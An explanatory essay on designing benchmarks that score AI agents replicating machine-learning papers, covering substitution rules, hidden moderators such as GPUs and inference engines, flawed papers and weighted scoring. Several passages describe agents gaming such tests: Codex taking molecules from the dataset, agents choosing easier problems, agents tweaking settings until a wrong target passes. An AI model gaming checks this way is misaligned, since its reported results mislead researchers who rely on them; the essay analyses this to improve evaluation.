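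The substitution rule is sensibly based on what the paper contributed, but its line between full and toy attempts doesn't always match how well an attempt tests the paper's claim. Suppose a paper reports that a prompting method improves accuracy on 11 sets of questions. An agent that uses the original model on eight of them has reduced the scope, so its attempt could count as toy even though eight sets test the claim quite well. An agent that runs all 11 with a different model gets full credit, although a prompting method can easily help one model and not another. "Similar class" is also vague enough that two judges could disagree about the same swap.

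### Listing what the claim depends on

The test is more consistent if the builders list, before any agent starts, the features that the claim depends on and let everything else vary. They can apply Nosek and Errington's two conditions to each feature. A feature can vary only if finding the effect after changing it would support the claim and not finding the effect would count against the claim.

The requirements for an attempt depend on which claim the benchmark's builders choose to test. SharpZO's central claim is that it outperforms other methods that avoid backpropagation. To test that claim, an attempt must also avoid backpropagation, compare SharpZO with a properly tuned rival, and give both methods the same number of training examples. The GPU and the software library can vary. The version of CLIP, the model that SharpZO adapts, can probably vary too if both methods use the same one,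 because the claimed advantage presumably isn't limited to one version. But if the builders choose 79.42% as the target, the CLIP version has to be fixed, because a stronger version could reach that number with a worse method.

The second example is a Replica figure from *The AI Scientist*, a 2024 paper that includes an automated reviewer of research papers. Part of the claim is that the reviewer becomes more accurate when it reflects on its own review and revises it. Faraday implemented five rounds of reflection and found an improvement, while Codex used a single critique and found almost none. Codex's result is no reason to doubt the paper, because the missing rounds are an obvious explanation. The number of rounds therefore belongs on the list, as does the comparison with the same reviewer without reflection.

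If the claim is about automated reviewers in general, an attempt could use a different language model for the reviewer than the original's GPT-4o. It can also review fewer papers, but not so few that sampling error could hide a modest improvement. With 50 papers, an accuracy of around 65% has a standard error of almost 7 percentage points, which is enough to do so. Benchmark builders should therefore set a minimum for anything they allow agents to reduce.

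### Too strict or too loose

If the rule is too strict, an agent's safest strategy is to run the authors' code unchanged, which follows their procedure perfectly but shows little about whether the agent understood the method. A strict rule can also penalize good work. For example, a ban on changing the authors' code would have disallowed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's repair of the TabDPT script.

If the rule is too loose, an agent can test an easier claim and get credit for the original one. ChemVAE is a model that generates molecules by searching a space it has learned. When Codex tried to replicate a figure from the ChemVAE paper, it built a version that couldn't turn points in that space back into molecules, so it took every molecule in the figure from the dataset. A stronger agent, such as Faraday, can also drift toward easier problems. Falck and colleagues showed Faraday's work to researchers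 behind four of the original papers. Their feedback was partly positive, but one comment was that the problem Faraday had selected was "probably too easy".

For a benchmark, being too lenient about the central mechanism is usually a worse mistake than being too strict about minor details. If the agent tested something else, the score won't show it, whereas a person can find most of the failures caused by strictness by reading the logs. It makes sense to be strict about the listed features and lenient about the rest, as long as the agent reports every change it made.

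The list of details that matter could still be wrong. Before the Many Labs 5 results were known, 31 researchers bet on which protocols would succeed. On average, they gave the old protocols a 29% chance and the revised ones 30%, and their bets barely correlated with the outcomes (0.07). Only two of the 20 protocols succeeded, so there wasn't much to predict, but the bets are hardly evidence that experts can tell which details matter.

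An advantage of machine learning is that benchmark builders can often change one feature in a reference run and measure the effect. For SharpZO, they could try a dozen such changes in under three hours of GPU time. This is impractical for a target that takes days to train, so it is safer to keep a feature fixed if its importance is uncertain.

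## Unreported conditions that change the result

Benchmark builders can keep a condition fixed only if they know about it. A hidden moderator is a condition that the original paper doesn't report but that changes whether an effect appears or how strong it is. Psychologists have often blamed hidden moderators for failed replications, usually without testing the explanation. In machine learning, likely hidden moderators include the library version and the type of GPU, which builders can often test directly.

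### The argument from context

In *Alleged Crisis and Illusion of Exact Replication*, Stroebe and Strack (2014) argue that repeating a procedure exactly doesn't guarantee a test of the same idea. In a 1959 study, female students read obscene words aloud as an embarrassing initiation into a group. Stroebe and Strack suspect that today's students might be more amused than embarrassed, in which case an exact repetition would no longer test the effect of embarrassment.

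Stroebe and Strack make the same argument about a well-known failed replication. American students who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly down a corridor, but a Belgian team couldn't replicate this in 2012. Stroebe and Strack suggest that the French translations may have had different associations, or that Belgians may no longer think of old people as slow, though they admit that this is speculative. The Belgian team had checked that the words brought old people to mind, but not that they brought slowness to mind. Stroebe and Strack conclude that a failed replication is uninformative unless the replicators show, with a separate check, that their procedure produced the mental state the theory is about.

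Such checks are a good idea, but the argument is one-sided if only failed replications need them. The blog Replication Index criticises a similar article for looking hard for faults in replications while barely discussing publication bias or selective reporting in the originals. *The replication crisis* attributes another objection to Berger (2016), that context is so vague it can account for any unexplained difference. No two studies have identical contexts, so someone defending the original result can always find a difference after a replication fails.

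Van Bavel and colleagues tried to support the argument with data in 2016. They had psychologists rate how much context would matter to each of the 100 studies in the 2015 psychology project. NCSE's *Scientific Study Proves Scientific Studies Can't Prove Anything* quotes Van Bavel's example of a study whose result is likely to depend on context, a test of whether an advertisement for a "color-blind" workplace reassures African Americans. The result of a study on how people encode abstract shapes probably wouldn't depend on context. The raters didn't know which studies had replicated, according to Medical Xpress' *When it comes to replicating studies, context matters* (2016). Studies rated as more dependent on context replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.23.

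In *The association between “contextual dependence” and replicability in psychology may be spurious*, Inbar notes that social psychology studies were rated as more dependent on context than cognitive psychology studies and also replicated less often (28% against 53%). Any difference between the two fields could therefore explain the correlation between context ratings and replication. The correlation was only −0.08 within social psychology and −0.04 within cognitive psychology.

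This undermines Van Bavel and colleagues' conclusion, but it doesn't show that context is irrelevant. With only 57 social and 43 cognitive studies, the 95% intervals for the two correlations run from about −0.33 to 0.18 and from −0.34 to 0.26, so both include −0.23. Inbar also accepts that cognitive findings may replicate more often because they depend less on context. The ratings can't separate that explanation from the many other differences between the fields.

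### How much effects vary between sites

Running the same study in many places is a more direct way to look for hidden moderators. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) tried to replicate 28 psychology findings, each in about half of 125 samples. The samples included 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. The median difference between two groups was 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications.

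Differences between sites mostly don't explain this drop, since few of the effects were strong at some sites and absent at others. The researchers estimated tau, the standard deviation of the true effect between sites, at above 0.20 for one finding, around 0.10 for eight, and near zero for the other 19. If an effect averages 0.15 and has a tau of 0.10, about 95% of sites will have true effects between −0.05 and 0.35, well below an original effect of 0.60.

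The one finding with a larger tau had a real moderator. Participants saw a map of an imaginary city and marked where a rich or a poor person might live. Americans put the rich person further north, while people in Hong Kong put the rich person further south. The original researchers had found the same difference and explained it by where wealthy people live in each place. At their suggestion, the replicators selected only participants, from any country, who said that wealth in their hometown tended to be in the north. The effect rose from 0.40 to 0.99.

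For 12 of the 28 findings, original authors or reviewers named in advance a condition or group that might be necessary for the effect, but the data clearly supported only one of these suggestions and gave weak or partial support to two. One unsupported suggestion concerned a study that had found that people solve logic problems better when the text is hard to read. Its authors recommended using only English-speaking participants tested in a laboratory, but among 2,580 such people the effect was −0.03, compared with 0.64 in the original.

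*Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size* (Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen, 2020) examined 68 effects from 13 multi-laboratory projects. For 48 of them, the variation between sites was not statistically significant. The projects had good power to detect medium or large variation, but only 43% power on average to detect small variation, so they could easily have missed some. Larger effects also tended to vary more, and an effect that averages zero is usually near zero at every site. This makes it harder to defend a finding that failed to replicate by arguing that it holds under other conditions.

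Goldberg and van der Linden, in *The Importance of Heterogeneity in Large-Scale Replications*, argue that the variation between sites in Many Labs 2 matters for failed replications. This seems right for a single replication of a small effect. If the average effect is 0.15 and the standard deviation between sites (tau) is 0.10, about 7% of sites would have a true effect in the wrong direction, and a team at one of them could fail to replicate the effect without making a mistake. But variation between sites can't explain why an effect disappears from the average of 60 samples.

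Researchers have tested two other predictions of the hidden moderator argument. If replications fail because the replicators lack skill, more accomplished researchers should do better. Protzko and Schooler (2020), in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, compared 100 researchers who had each attempted one of five studies and found no relationship between their success and their h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite them. The h-index is a crude measure of laboratory skill, though. If replications fail because the context differs, findings that the original researchers had already repeated in varied forms should replicate more often. Kunert (2016), in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, found that they didn't.

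Many Labs 2 used nearly the same materials and procedure at every site, so comparing the sites can't reveal a moderator that was present at all of them.

### The pen and the camera

In 1988, Strack, Martin and Stepper reported that people found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile, than when they held it between their lips, which prevents one. The difference was 0.82 points on a ten-point scale. In 2016, Wagenmakers and colleagues published a replication by 17 laboratories with 1,894 participants. The average difference was 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.16.

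All 17 laboratories in the replication filmed participants to check that they held the pen correctly. Strack later suggested that the camera might have made people self-conscious and suppressed the effect. The replication couldn't test this because it had no unfilmed group for comparison.

In 2018, Noah, Schul and Mayo randomly assigned 166 people to do the task with or without a camera, and found the effect only without the camera. This was the right kind of test, but the sample was small. An effect can easily be significant in one condition and not in the other when the true effects are the same, so the two effects have to be compared directly. With about 41 people in each of the four groups, that comparison would be significant only about 36% of the time, even if the camera completely removed an effect of half a standard deviation.

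In 2022, Coles and colleagues, a group that included both supporters and critics of the theory, published a larger study of 3,878 people in 19 countries, using conditions meant to give the effect its best chance. People felt happier after copying a smile in a photograph or deliberately moving their facial muscles into a smile. The evidence for the pen method was less clear. The broader theory therefore looks better than the 2016 result suggested, but nobody has established that the camera caused that failure, because Coles and colleagues didn't vary whether participants were filmed.

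RECLAIM has the same gap as the 17 laboratories, because Salunkhe and colleagues ran all 400 attempts on one computing cluster. If a feature of that cluster prevents every agent from reaching a target, comparing the agents won't reveal it. But for many papers, testing such a feature would take hours instead of years.

### Hardware and numerical precision

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can make (a + b) + c slightly different from a + (b + c). The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on the type of GPU, how many GPUs share the work, and how many questions they process at once. The differences are tiny, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a different token early on can change everything that follows. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability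 of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable token, a setting that researchers often assume will produce the same answer every time. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With the 32-bit format FP32, it was zero.

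The 9.15 points are large partly because the competition has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation for the same model was 1.04 points. If no hardware combination is consistently better than the others, this variation behaves much like seed noise, and averaging several runs reduces it. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several runs with random sampling, or using FP32 for a single run.

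### Inference software

Differences between inference engines, the programs that run trained language models, can be harder to average away. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five engines and compared the scores with those from Hugging Face's transformers library. They kept the weights, prompts, decoding settings and GPU the same. The largest gap was for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 78.5% with the transformers library and 61.9% with Ollama.

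Two of Ollama's defaults were mostly responsible. It added an extra start-of-text marker to a prompt that was already finished, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. It also penalised the model for repeating words, which is harmful when a model has to refer to the same quantities throughout a calculation. Switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the original gap, so they presumably overlap.

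After the researchers corrected such defaults, smaller differences remained, but they didn't consistently favour any engine. Many engines, for example, reuse calculations for text they have already processed. Switching this off raised the same model's score on GPQA, a set of 198 science questions, by 3.5 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points in another engine, llama.cpp.

These differences are large enough to change whether a replication passes a benchmark. If the target were the transformers score on GSM8K, RECLAIM's 5% tolerance would pass three of the five engines and fail Ollama and LMDeploy. On GPQA, where the model scored 33.3%, three of the five would fail. In each case, the agent could have done everything else correctly.

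Benchmark builders wouldn't discover the engine's effect by repeating runs on one engine. Pape and colleagues ran each configuration with 12 seeds, and most configurations gave the same score every time. Reference runs on one engine would therefore produce a prediction interval with almost no width, which would be far too strict for an agent free to choose another engine. Builders can either specify the engine or make reference runs on several.

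Comparisons between models are less vulnerable. Pape and colleagues checked whether each engine ranked the five models in the same order as the transformers library, and 19 of 20 rankings matched, but most of these models were far apart. The one reversal involved two models that were 2.5 points apart with the transformers library, so a target claim with a lead of that size could still depend on the engine.

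### Data and details in the code

Data can also differ in ways the paper doesn't mention. When Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce 22 AI papers, they found five cases in which the dataset online didn't match the one in the paper. In four cases, the original authors hadn't shared their preprocessed data, and in four they hadn't described how they split the data for training and testing. A mismatched dataset was the strongest predictor of failure in the team's statistical model, followed by an undescribed split. With so few papers, the ranking is only suggestive.

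The reinforcement learning method PPO became popular partly because it outperformed an older method, TRPO. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues tested both methods with and without implementation details that papers treated as minor or didn't mention, such as how the code scaled rewards and lowered the learning rate during training. They found that these details accounted for most of PPO's advantage. An agent that implemented only PPO's main idea could therefore follow the PPO paper's argument correctly and still fail to reproduce its results.

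Authors often leave too little information to rebuild their software environment. Pape and colleagues found 6,098 papers that ran language models locally and linked to a GitHub repository. About 63% of the repositories listed the required software in some form. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, found the two most common kinds of list in 39% of repositories from ICML 2024 papers, but they looked at a wider range of papers and counted fewer kinds of file. These lists don't have to give version numbers, so an agent that follows one may install newer software than the authors used.

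### A two-by-two test

When an agent misses the target, builders can use four experiments to separate the effect of its code from the effect of the environment, which includes the hardware, the installed software and the copy of the data. They run the original code and the agent's code, each in the original environment and in the benchmark's. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) uses a larger design of this kind, combining five ways of running a model with different models, benchmarks and generation settings.

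This table shows the most useful patterns. "Yes" means that the run reached the target.

| Authors' code, authors' environment | Authors' code, benchmark | Agent's code, authors' environment | Agent's code, benchmark | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The agent made a mistake, or the paper omits a detail in the code |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Something in the benchmark's environment prevents the result |
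| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The agent's code relies on something that the authors' code sets for itself |
| Yes | No | No | No | The environment matters, and the agent's code has another problem |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | The released code isn't what produced the result, or the agent reached the number in another way |
| No | No | No | No | The paper is wrong, or the builders haven't recreated the authors' conditions |

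Only the first pattern could be a straightforward failure by the agent. Even then, someone has to compare the two programs to tell whether the agent ignored the paper or the paper left something out. In the second pattern, the builders should correct the environment or remove the target, because no agent could be expected to reach it in that environment. The third pattern could arise if the original code switched off Ollama's repetition penalty and the agent's code left it on. If the paper reported that setting, the agent should have used it.

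The actual scores show more than a yes or no. Let $a_o$ and $a_b$ be the scores of the authors' code in the original and benchmark environments, and $g_o$ and $g_b$ the scores of the agent's code. The average effect of moving to the benchmark's environment is

$$E=\frac{(a_b-a_o)+(g_b-g_o)}{2}$$

and the average effect of using the agent's code is

$$C=\frac{(g_o-a_o)+(g_b-a_b)}{2}$$

The interaction, $I=(g_b-g_o)-(a_b-a_o)$, shows whether the environment affects the two programs differently.

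Suppose a paper reports 80.0. The authors' code scores 80.1 in its original environment and 75.9 in the benchmark's, and the agent's code scores 79.6 and 75.5. Then $E$ is −4.15, $C$ is −0.45 and $I$ is 0.1, so nearly all of the agent's shortfall comes from the environment. If each score comes from one run with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of $E$ is also 0.8, and noise is very unlikely to explain a drop of 4.15. The standard error of $I$ is 1.6, so an interaction would have to exceed about 3.1 points to be clearly distinguishable from noise. With one run per cell, the third pattern in the table could therefore easily arise by chance.

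Builders don't need all four runs for every paper. The most useful is the authors' code in the benchmark's environment. Builders can make this reference run before any agent starts. If it reaches the target, the environment doesn't prevent the result, and an agent's failure is much harder to blame on the environment. If it misses, builders can try to recreate the authors' environment. They need to run the agent's code in both environments only when an attempt fails and the cause is unclear.

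Recreating the original environment may be impossible if the hardware was unusual or the software wasn't recorded. Salunkhe and colleagues report that their cluster seldom matches the original hardware and software. Benchmark builders can still vary the conditions they suspect affect the result, one at a time, starting with those that are easy to change, such as numerical precision or the inference engine.

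### When the authors released no code

Half of the two-by-two test is missing for RECLAIM's 33 Reimplement papers. The obvious substitute is a reference implementation that the benchmark's builders write from the paper. If it reaches the target in the benchmark's environment, the result is attainable there, but the paper may still lack a detail that the builders guessed correctly. They should write down every guess and either tell the agents or accept any reasonable alternative.

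If the reference implementation doesn't reproduce the paper's result, the builders can't tell whether they made a mistake, the paper is wrong, or an unreported condition is responsible. A second implementation by someone who hasn't seen the first would help. If the two miss by very different amounts, the cause is probably a mistake in at least one of them or different guesses about an unreported condition. If they agree with each other but not with the paper, it becomes more likely that the paper contains an error or that both got the same unreported condition wrong, though both could also have misread the same sentence. The builders can then ask the authors. If nobody can reproduce the result, it shouldn't count towards an agent's score.

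An agent can also show that a target is attainable in the benchmark's environment by reaching it honestly and with the right experiment. But failure by every agent is weak evidence that the target is unattainable, especially on a benchmark where most attempts fail.

### When a moderator should change the verdict

An agent that fails to replicate a result can easily blame a difference in hardware, just as a psychologist can blame a difference in culture. Benchmark builders should accept such an explanation only if it is specific, someone proposed it before knowing the outcome, and a test supports it.

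The explanation "Ollama's repetition penalty lowered the score, and switching it off will bring the result within the tolerance" is specific enough to test with one run, whereas "the hardware was different" doesn't identify what to change.

A claim that an unreported condition changes the result only needs to be made before the run that tests it. Requiring it before the first failure would be too strict, since people often find a cause by investigating a failed run. Strack mentioned the camera only after the 17 laboratories had finished, but Noah and colleagues could still test that explanation fairly with new participants.

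An agent that tries 20 settings and reports only the one that reaches the target hasn't tested whether that setting matters. If all 20 are irrelevant and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass about 64% of the time. The benchmark's builders should repeat the successful setting with new seeds. If the paper claims that its method beats a baseline, they should also apply the setting to the baseline, because a change that helps both methods equally doesn't explain why the agent failed to reproduce the lead.

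If the test supports the claim and the paper didn't report the condition, the builders should correct the environment or the instructions and give every agent another attempt at that paper. Changing only the verdict of the agent that complained would be unfair to the others. If the test is too expensive to run, a failure should stand only if the reference run reached the target under the same conditions. Otherwise, the builders should leave the paper out of every agent's score.

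## Papers that are unclear or wrong

Some replications fail because of the paper itself, and no change of hardware or software will fix them. The paper may omit a detail, contain an ambiguous sentence, or come with code that doesn't do what it describes. The result may also be false. Any of these problems can leave an agent with a number that doesn't match the reported one, but they call for different responses from benchmark builders.

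### An example of each fault

One paper in SAI's audit of ICML 2026 papers included a table of reliability figures from a judge model. According to 程, the released code contained neither the judge nor any script that could generate the table. Anyone repeating that work has to fill in whatever the paper doesn't explain.

A paper's wording can be ambiguous even when no details are missing. *Falsification logbook* (ProCreations) examines a claim that scores on part of a reasoning test called REL drop 45% as the problems get more complex. The 45% could mean 45 percentage points or 45% of the starting score. The paper's own results give a drop of 26.13 points, or 35.19%, so the claim fails under both readings. If the drop had been 45 points, an agent that looked for a 45% relative drop would have wrongly called the claim false.

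A paper and its code can also be inconsistent on a side issue even when the main result is fine. For example, algorise reproduced the core claim of Agora, a system that uses language models to find bugs in the protocols that keep networked computers in agreement. But the released files contained an out-of-date table of ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. An agent asked to match the ablations would need to know which version to use.

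The last example is a result that may be false. Min-p is a method for choosing a language model's next word, and ICLR selected the paper on it for an oral presentation. Schaeffer (2026) objects that the analysis left out a baseline, and that only 1 of 12 comparisons was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. These problems show that the evidence was weak, but they don't show that min-p is useless. An agent could reproduce every published average in such a paper and still confirm a claim that the averages don't support.

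Award-winning papers can have these problems too. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025) gives the example of an ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper, which claimed that condensing a dataset helps protect privacy. Carlini and colleagues later published a rebuttal.

### How common these faults are

The most detailed record of missing information comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's plan to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. The team couldn't design a protocol for any of them from the paper alone. The data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for only 4 experiments, and for 68% the team couldn't get the data even by asking. The original authors were very or extremely helpful with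 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help or never replied. The team eventually repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers.

In machine learning, released code can fill many of the gaps in a paper's text, though it may not cover every step. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce recent articles from a psychology journal. They found 58% of the articles fully reproducible from the authors' final dataset, but only 28% from the raw data. Running the analysis was often easier than working out how the authors had cleaned the data and whom they had excluded. Unavailable raw data probably explains some of the drop too.

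Disagreements between paper and code are also common. Iversen and colleagues used an agent to audit NeurIPS papers, and it reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers that had code, with a median of seven per paper. Iversen and colleagues rated 388 of these as medium or high severity. Researchers who checked 120 of the findings judged only 1.7% incorrect, so most of the discrepancies are probably real.

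An audit like this may still miss many discrepancies. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real discrepancies from GitHub issues and reproducibility papers and created another 543 artificially. The best of the 22 language models tested found only 46.7% of the real ones. Models had particular trouble with details that the paper omitted. SciCoQA doesn't show how common discrepancies are, because its real examples had already been noticed by somebody. Its results suggest that benchmark builders can't rely on one pass by a language model to clear a paper.

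The largest count comes from economics. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on the data and code behind 4,452 articles from five leading journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%). Even a discrepancy in an appendix counts, so this doesn't mean that 78% of the articles are wrong. 程 describes a checker built on GPT-5 that flagged at least one objective error in 99.2% of papers from leading AI venues, but found errors that could change how readers interpret the results in only 31% of the NeurIPS papers.

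A result can also be fragile even if it reproduces exactly. Schwartz and colleagues tested 1,908 articles by removing one unit of data at a time. In 963 of them, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%.

False results are harder to count, because a failed replication has many possible causes. In the SCORE project, about half of the social science papers replicated. The cancer project's main results paper, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021), used seven methods to compare 158 effects. The researchers could apply five yes-or-no methods to 112 of these effects, and 46% of those passed at least three. These rates come from experiments on people, cells and animals, so they are a poor guide to how many machine learning results are false.

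### Fixing an unclear task

Starace and colleagues dealt with unclear papers in PaperBench by asking the papers' authors for clarification in advance. Two engineers drafted each paper's rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors then corrected it over several rounds. Starace and colleagues put the authors' clarifications in an addendum for each paper, which also noted anything the agent could ignore. Where necessary, they wrote a separate addendum that only the judge sees, with information that helps it grade accurately.

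This gives every agent the same information, from the people most likely to know. But it is slow, since a rubric and addendum together took many tens of hours per paper. If that means 50 hours, doing the same for RECLAIM's 100 papers would take one person about two and a half working years. It also limits which papers builders can use, since Starace and colleagues contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. They had already excluded papers without enough detail to replicate, and they filled the gaps they knew about in the rest. An agent's PaperBench score is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent would notice a gap in a paper.

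Letting agents question the authors during the run would test that skill, but many authors don't answer. Raff heard back about only half of the papers he asked about, and the cancer project did not do much better. Agents would also get different answers depending on who was available that week. With four agents making two enquiries per paper, each author would get eight messages. It would be more practical to collect questions in a pilot, send them to the authors once, and release each answer only to agents that ask for it.

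If builders can't reach a paper's authors, they can list the reasonable readings beforehand and accept any of them. This adds little work for the agent, but it fails if the pass mark is still the published number. Suppose one reading of a paper gives 80% accuracy and another gives 74%. An agent that chooses the second will fail a 5% tolerance around 80%, even though the builders accept that reading. Each reading therefore needs its own target value from its own reference run. Long lists also make it easier to pass by accident. If a faulty attempt has a 5% chance of landing on any one target, and four targets are far enough apart not to overlap, the attempt has a 20% chance of hitting one of them.

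The agent could instead run the experiment under every reading. If all the readings support the claim, or all contradict it, the ambiguity doesn't matter, as with REL's 45%. But three unclear details with two readings each make eight combinations. At 14.8 GPU-hours per run, the median in RECLAIM's pool of 200 papers, eight runs take 118 GPU-hours, more than the benchmark's largest budget. Changing one detail at a time takes only four runs, or 59 GPU-hours, but can miss details that matter only in combination. The agent has to report every run, because otherwise it could pick the reading that happens to match.

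Dropping the task is the easiest remedy, and sometimes the only one. 程 reports that four of the papers in SAI's audit depended on models that are no longer online. But after tasks are dropped, the remaining papers are no longer typical. The cancer project's team published detailed plans for replicating 29 papers but finished the work for only 18. According to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* (2021), the replication attempts for four of the other 11 papers produced no experimental outcomes, and the rest produced incomplete ones. If the hardest papers to repeat are also the least reliable, the success rate for completed replications will be too high. Builders should at least report how many tasks they dropped and why, and decide which to drop before seeing any agent's score.

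When a paper and its code disagree, the right remedy depends on the claim being replicated. The published number usually came from the code, so an agent that has to match the number should normally follow the code. One exception is a paper in SAI's audit whose released model had trained about eight times as many parameters as advertised. Matching the paper's accuracy with that model would not show whether the method works as described.

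### How matching rewards false results

Suppose a paper reports 80% accuracy, but its evaluation script mistakenly counts padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long. The correct accuracy is 75%. A benchmark with a 5% tolerance accepts anything from 76% to 84%, so an agent that writes a correct evaluation gets 75% and fails, while one that copies the mistake gets 80% and passes. An agent that finds 75% suspicious and keeps changing settings until its accuracy is high enough also passes.

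If 20% of a benchmark's target results were wrong, an agent that replicated every paper correctly could score at most 80%, while an agent that always arrived at the published number would score 100%. Training an agent on these scores would teach it to confirm published mistakes.

Matching is much safer when the builders have checked the result themselves. CORE-Bench's makers reproduced every paper before including it, though rerunning faulty code can reproduce the fault. But if builders keep only papers that reproduce, "it reproduces" is always the right answer. Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of CORE-Bench in *ReplicatorBench* and list PaperBench as having the same single label. They contrast both with REPRO-Bench, whose 112 social science papers range from irreproducible to fully reproducible.

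### ReplicatorBench

ReplicatorBench includes claims that people have already tried to replicate without success. Nguyen and colleagues took 39 claims from SCORE, each from a different paper, choosing only claims with a clear pass or fail rule and enough documentation. In 20 cases the human team's replication met the criteria it had set in advance, and in 19 it didn't.

The agent first extracts 24 pieces of information about the original study. For observational studies, it also searches the web for new data that could test the claim. It then writes a plan, prepares the software and runs the analysis. In the easy version it gets the replication code, and in the hard version it must write its own. The builders supply the data for the analysis in both versions, so a failed search doesn't ruin the later stages. Finally, the agent decides whether the effect is statistically significant and follows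 the original pattern. A language model grades most of the 3,128 checkpoints, and the builders separately compare the agent's verdict with the human team's.

GPT-5 agreed with the human teams on 76.9% of the claims (30 of 39), o3 on 66.7%, GPT-4o on 61.5% and GPT-5-mini on 48.7%. An agent that always answered "criteria met" would have agreed on 51.3%, slightly more than GPT-5-mini. These models are well behind the current ones. With only 39 claims, GPT-5's result is compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 87%.

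GPT-5 scored 95 out of 100 for executing the analysis, so running code and reaching the right verdict are evidently different skills. Nguyen and colleagues found one reason the two can differ when they had agents translate the original code into Python. The translated code ran more often, but translation errors sometimes changed the numbers and led to the wrong conclusion.

ReplicatorBench grades agents against the human teams' verdicts on particular datasets, which may not be the truth about the claims. If a human team missed a real effect, an agent that analysed the same data properly would miss it too and get full marks. That is reasonable for measuring whether an agent can carry out a replication. It is less sensible to count an "inconclusive" answer as wrong, because an agent whose code has crashed then gets no credit for reporting the failure but has roughly an even chance of being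 right if it guesses.

### Giving correct rejections their own weight

ReplicatorBench is split nearly evenly between claims that hold and claims that don't, so an agent gains little by guessing. A benchmark drawn from a more reliable literature would have more claims that hold. If 80 of its 100 claims held, an agent that always answered "it holds" would be right 80% of the time without running anything.

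Suppose a careful agent confirms 80% of the true claims and rejects 70% of the false ones. It gets 64 + 14 = 78 right, two fewer than the agent that did no work. Plain accuracy wrongly ranks the careful agent lower because true claims are four times as common as false ones.

Let $a$ be the share of true claims that an agent confirms and $b$ the share of false claims that it rejects. If a fraction $p$ of the claims are true and each correct rejection gets weight $w$, the score is

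$$S=\frac{p\,a+w(1-p)\,b}{p+w(1-p)}$$

With $w=1$ this is ordinary accuracy. With $w=p/(1-p)$, which is 4 here, it becomes $(a+b)/2$, known as balanced accuracy.

| Agent | True claims confirmed (of 80) | False claims rejected (of 20) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "it holds" | 80 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Always "it doesn't hold" | 0 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| Guesses "it holds" 80% of the time | 64 | 4 | 68% | 50% |
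| Careful agent | 64 | 14 | 78% | 75% |

Nguyen and colleagues use a similar correction, averaging their measures over the two kinds of claim so that each counts equally.

Weighting can't make up for a shortage of false claims. If a benchmark has only 20, a rejection rate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Builders could create more by planting errors, as Baumgärtner and Gurevych did for SciCoQA, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

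Adding many false claims to a benchmark also makes an agent's rejections look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use. On a benchmark split evenly between true and false claims, 78% of the careful agent's rejections would be correct. In a literature where 80% of claims hold, the agent would reject 14 false claims and 16 true ones out of every 100 claims, so only 47% of its rejections would be correct. Builders should therefore report $a$ and $b$ separately, so that readers can calculate this percentage for the literature that interests them.

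An agent should also need evidence to reject a claim. Otherwise, an agent that never gets any code to run could answer "it doesn't hold" every time and score 50%. To earn credit, an agent should have to run an experiment that tests the claim and get roughly the value from the builders' reference run. In the padding example, that value is about 75%.

### The ICML 2026 challenge

Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, tested this kind of scoring on a large scale in a challenge that ran from July 15 to August 2, 2026. The participants' coding agents tested a list of claims extracted from each paper. Hugging Face's guide required the agents to attempt a reproduction even if the paper had no released code or data. The agents had to publish a page for every claim with the commands they ran and the results. They also had to release their scripts and other files.

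The automated judge gave the same two points for fully refuting a claim as for fully reproducing it, so a paper with N claims was worth up to 2N points. Several people could work on the same paper, but each could earn points for only one logbook per paper. The organisers offered $4,000 in GPU credits, including $500 for the best falsification or negative result. Candidates for that prize had to publish the full record of their agent's session, and Hugging Face promised to check all the winners by hand.

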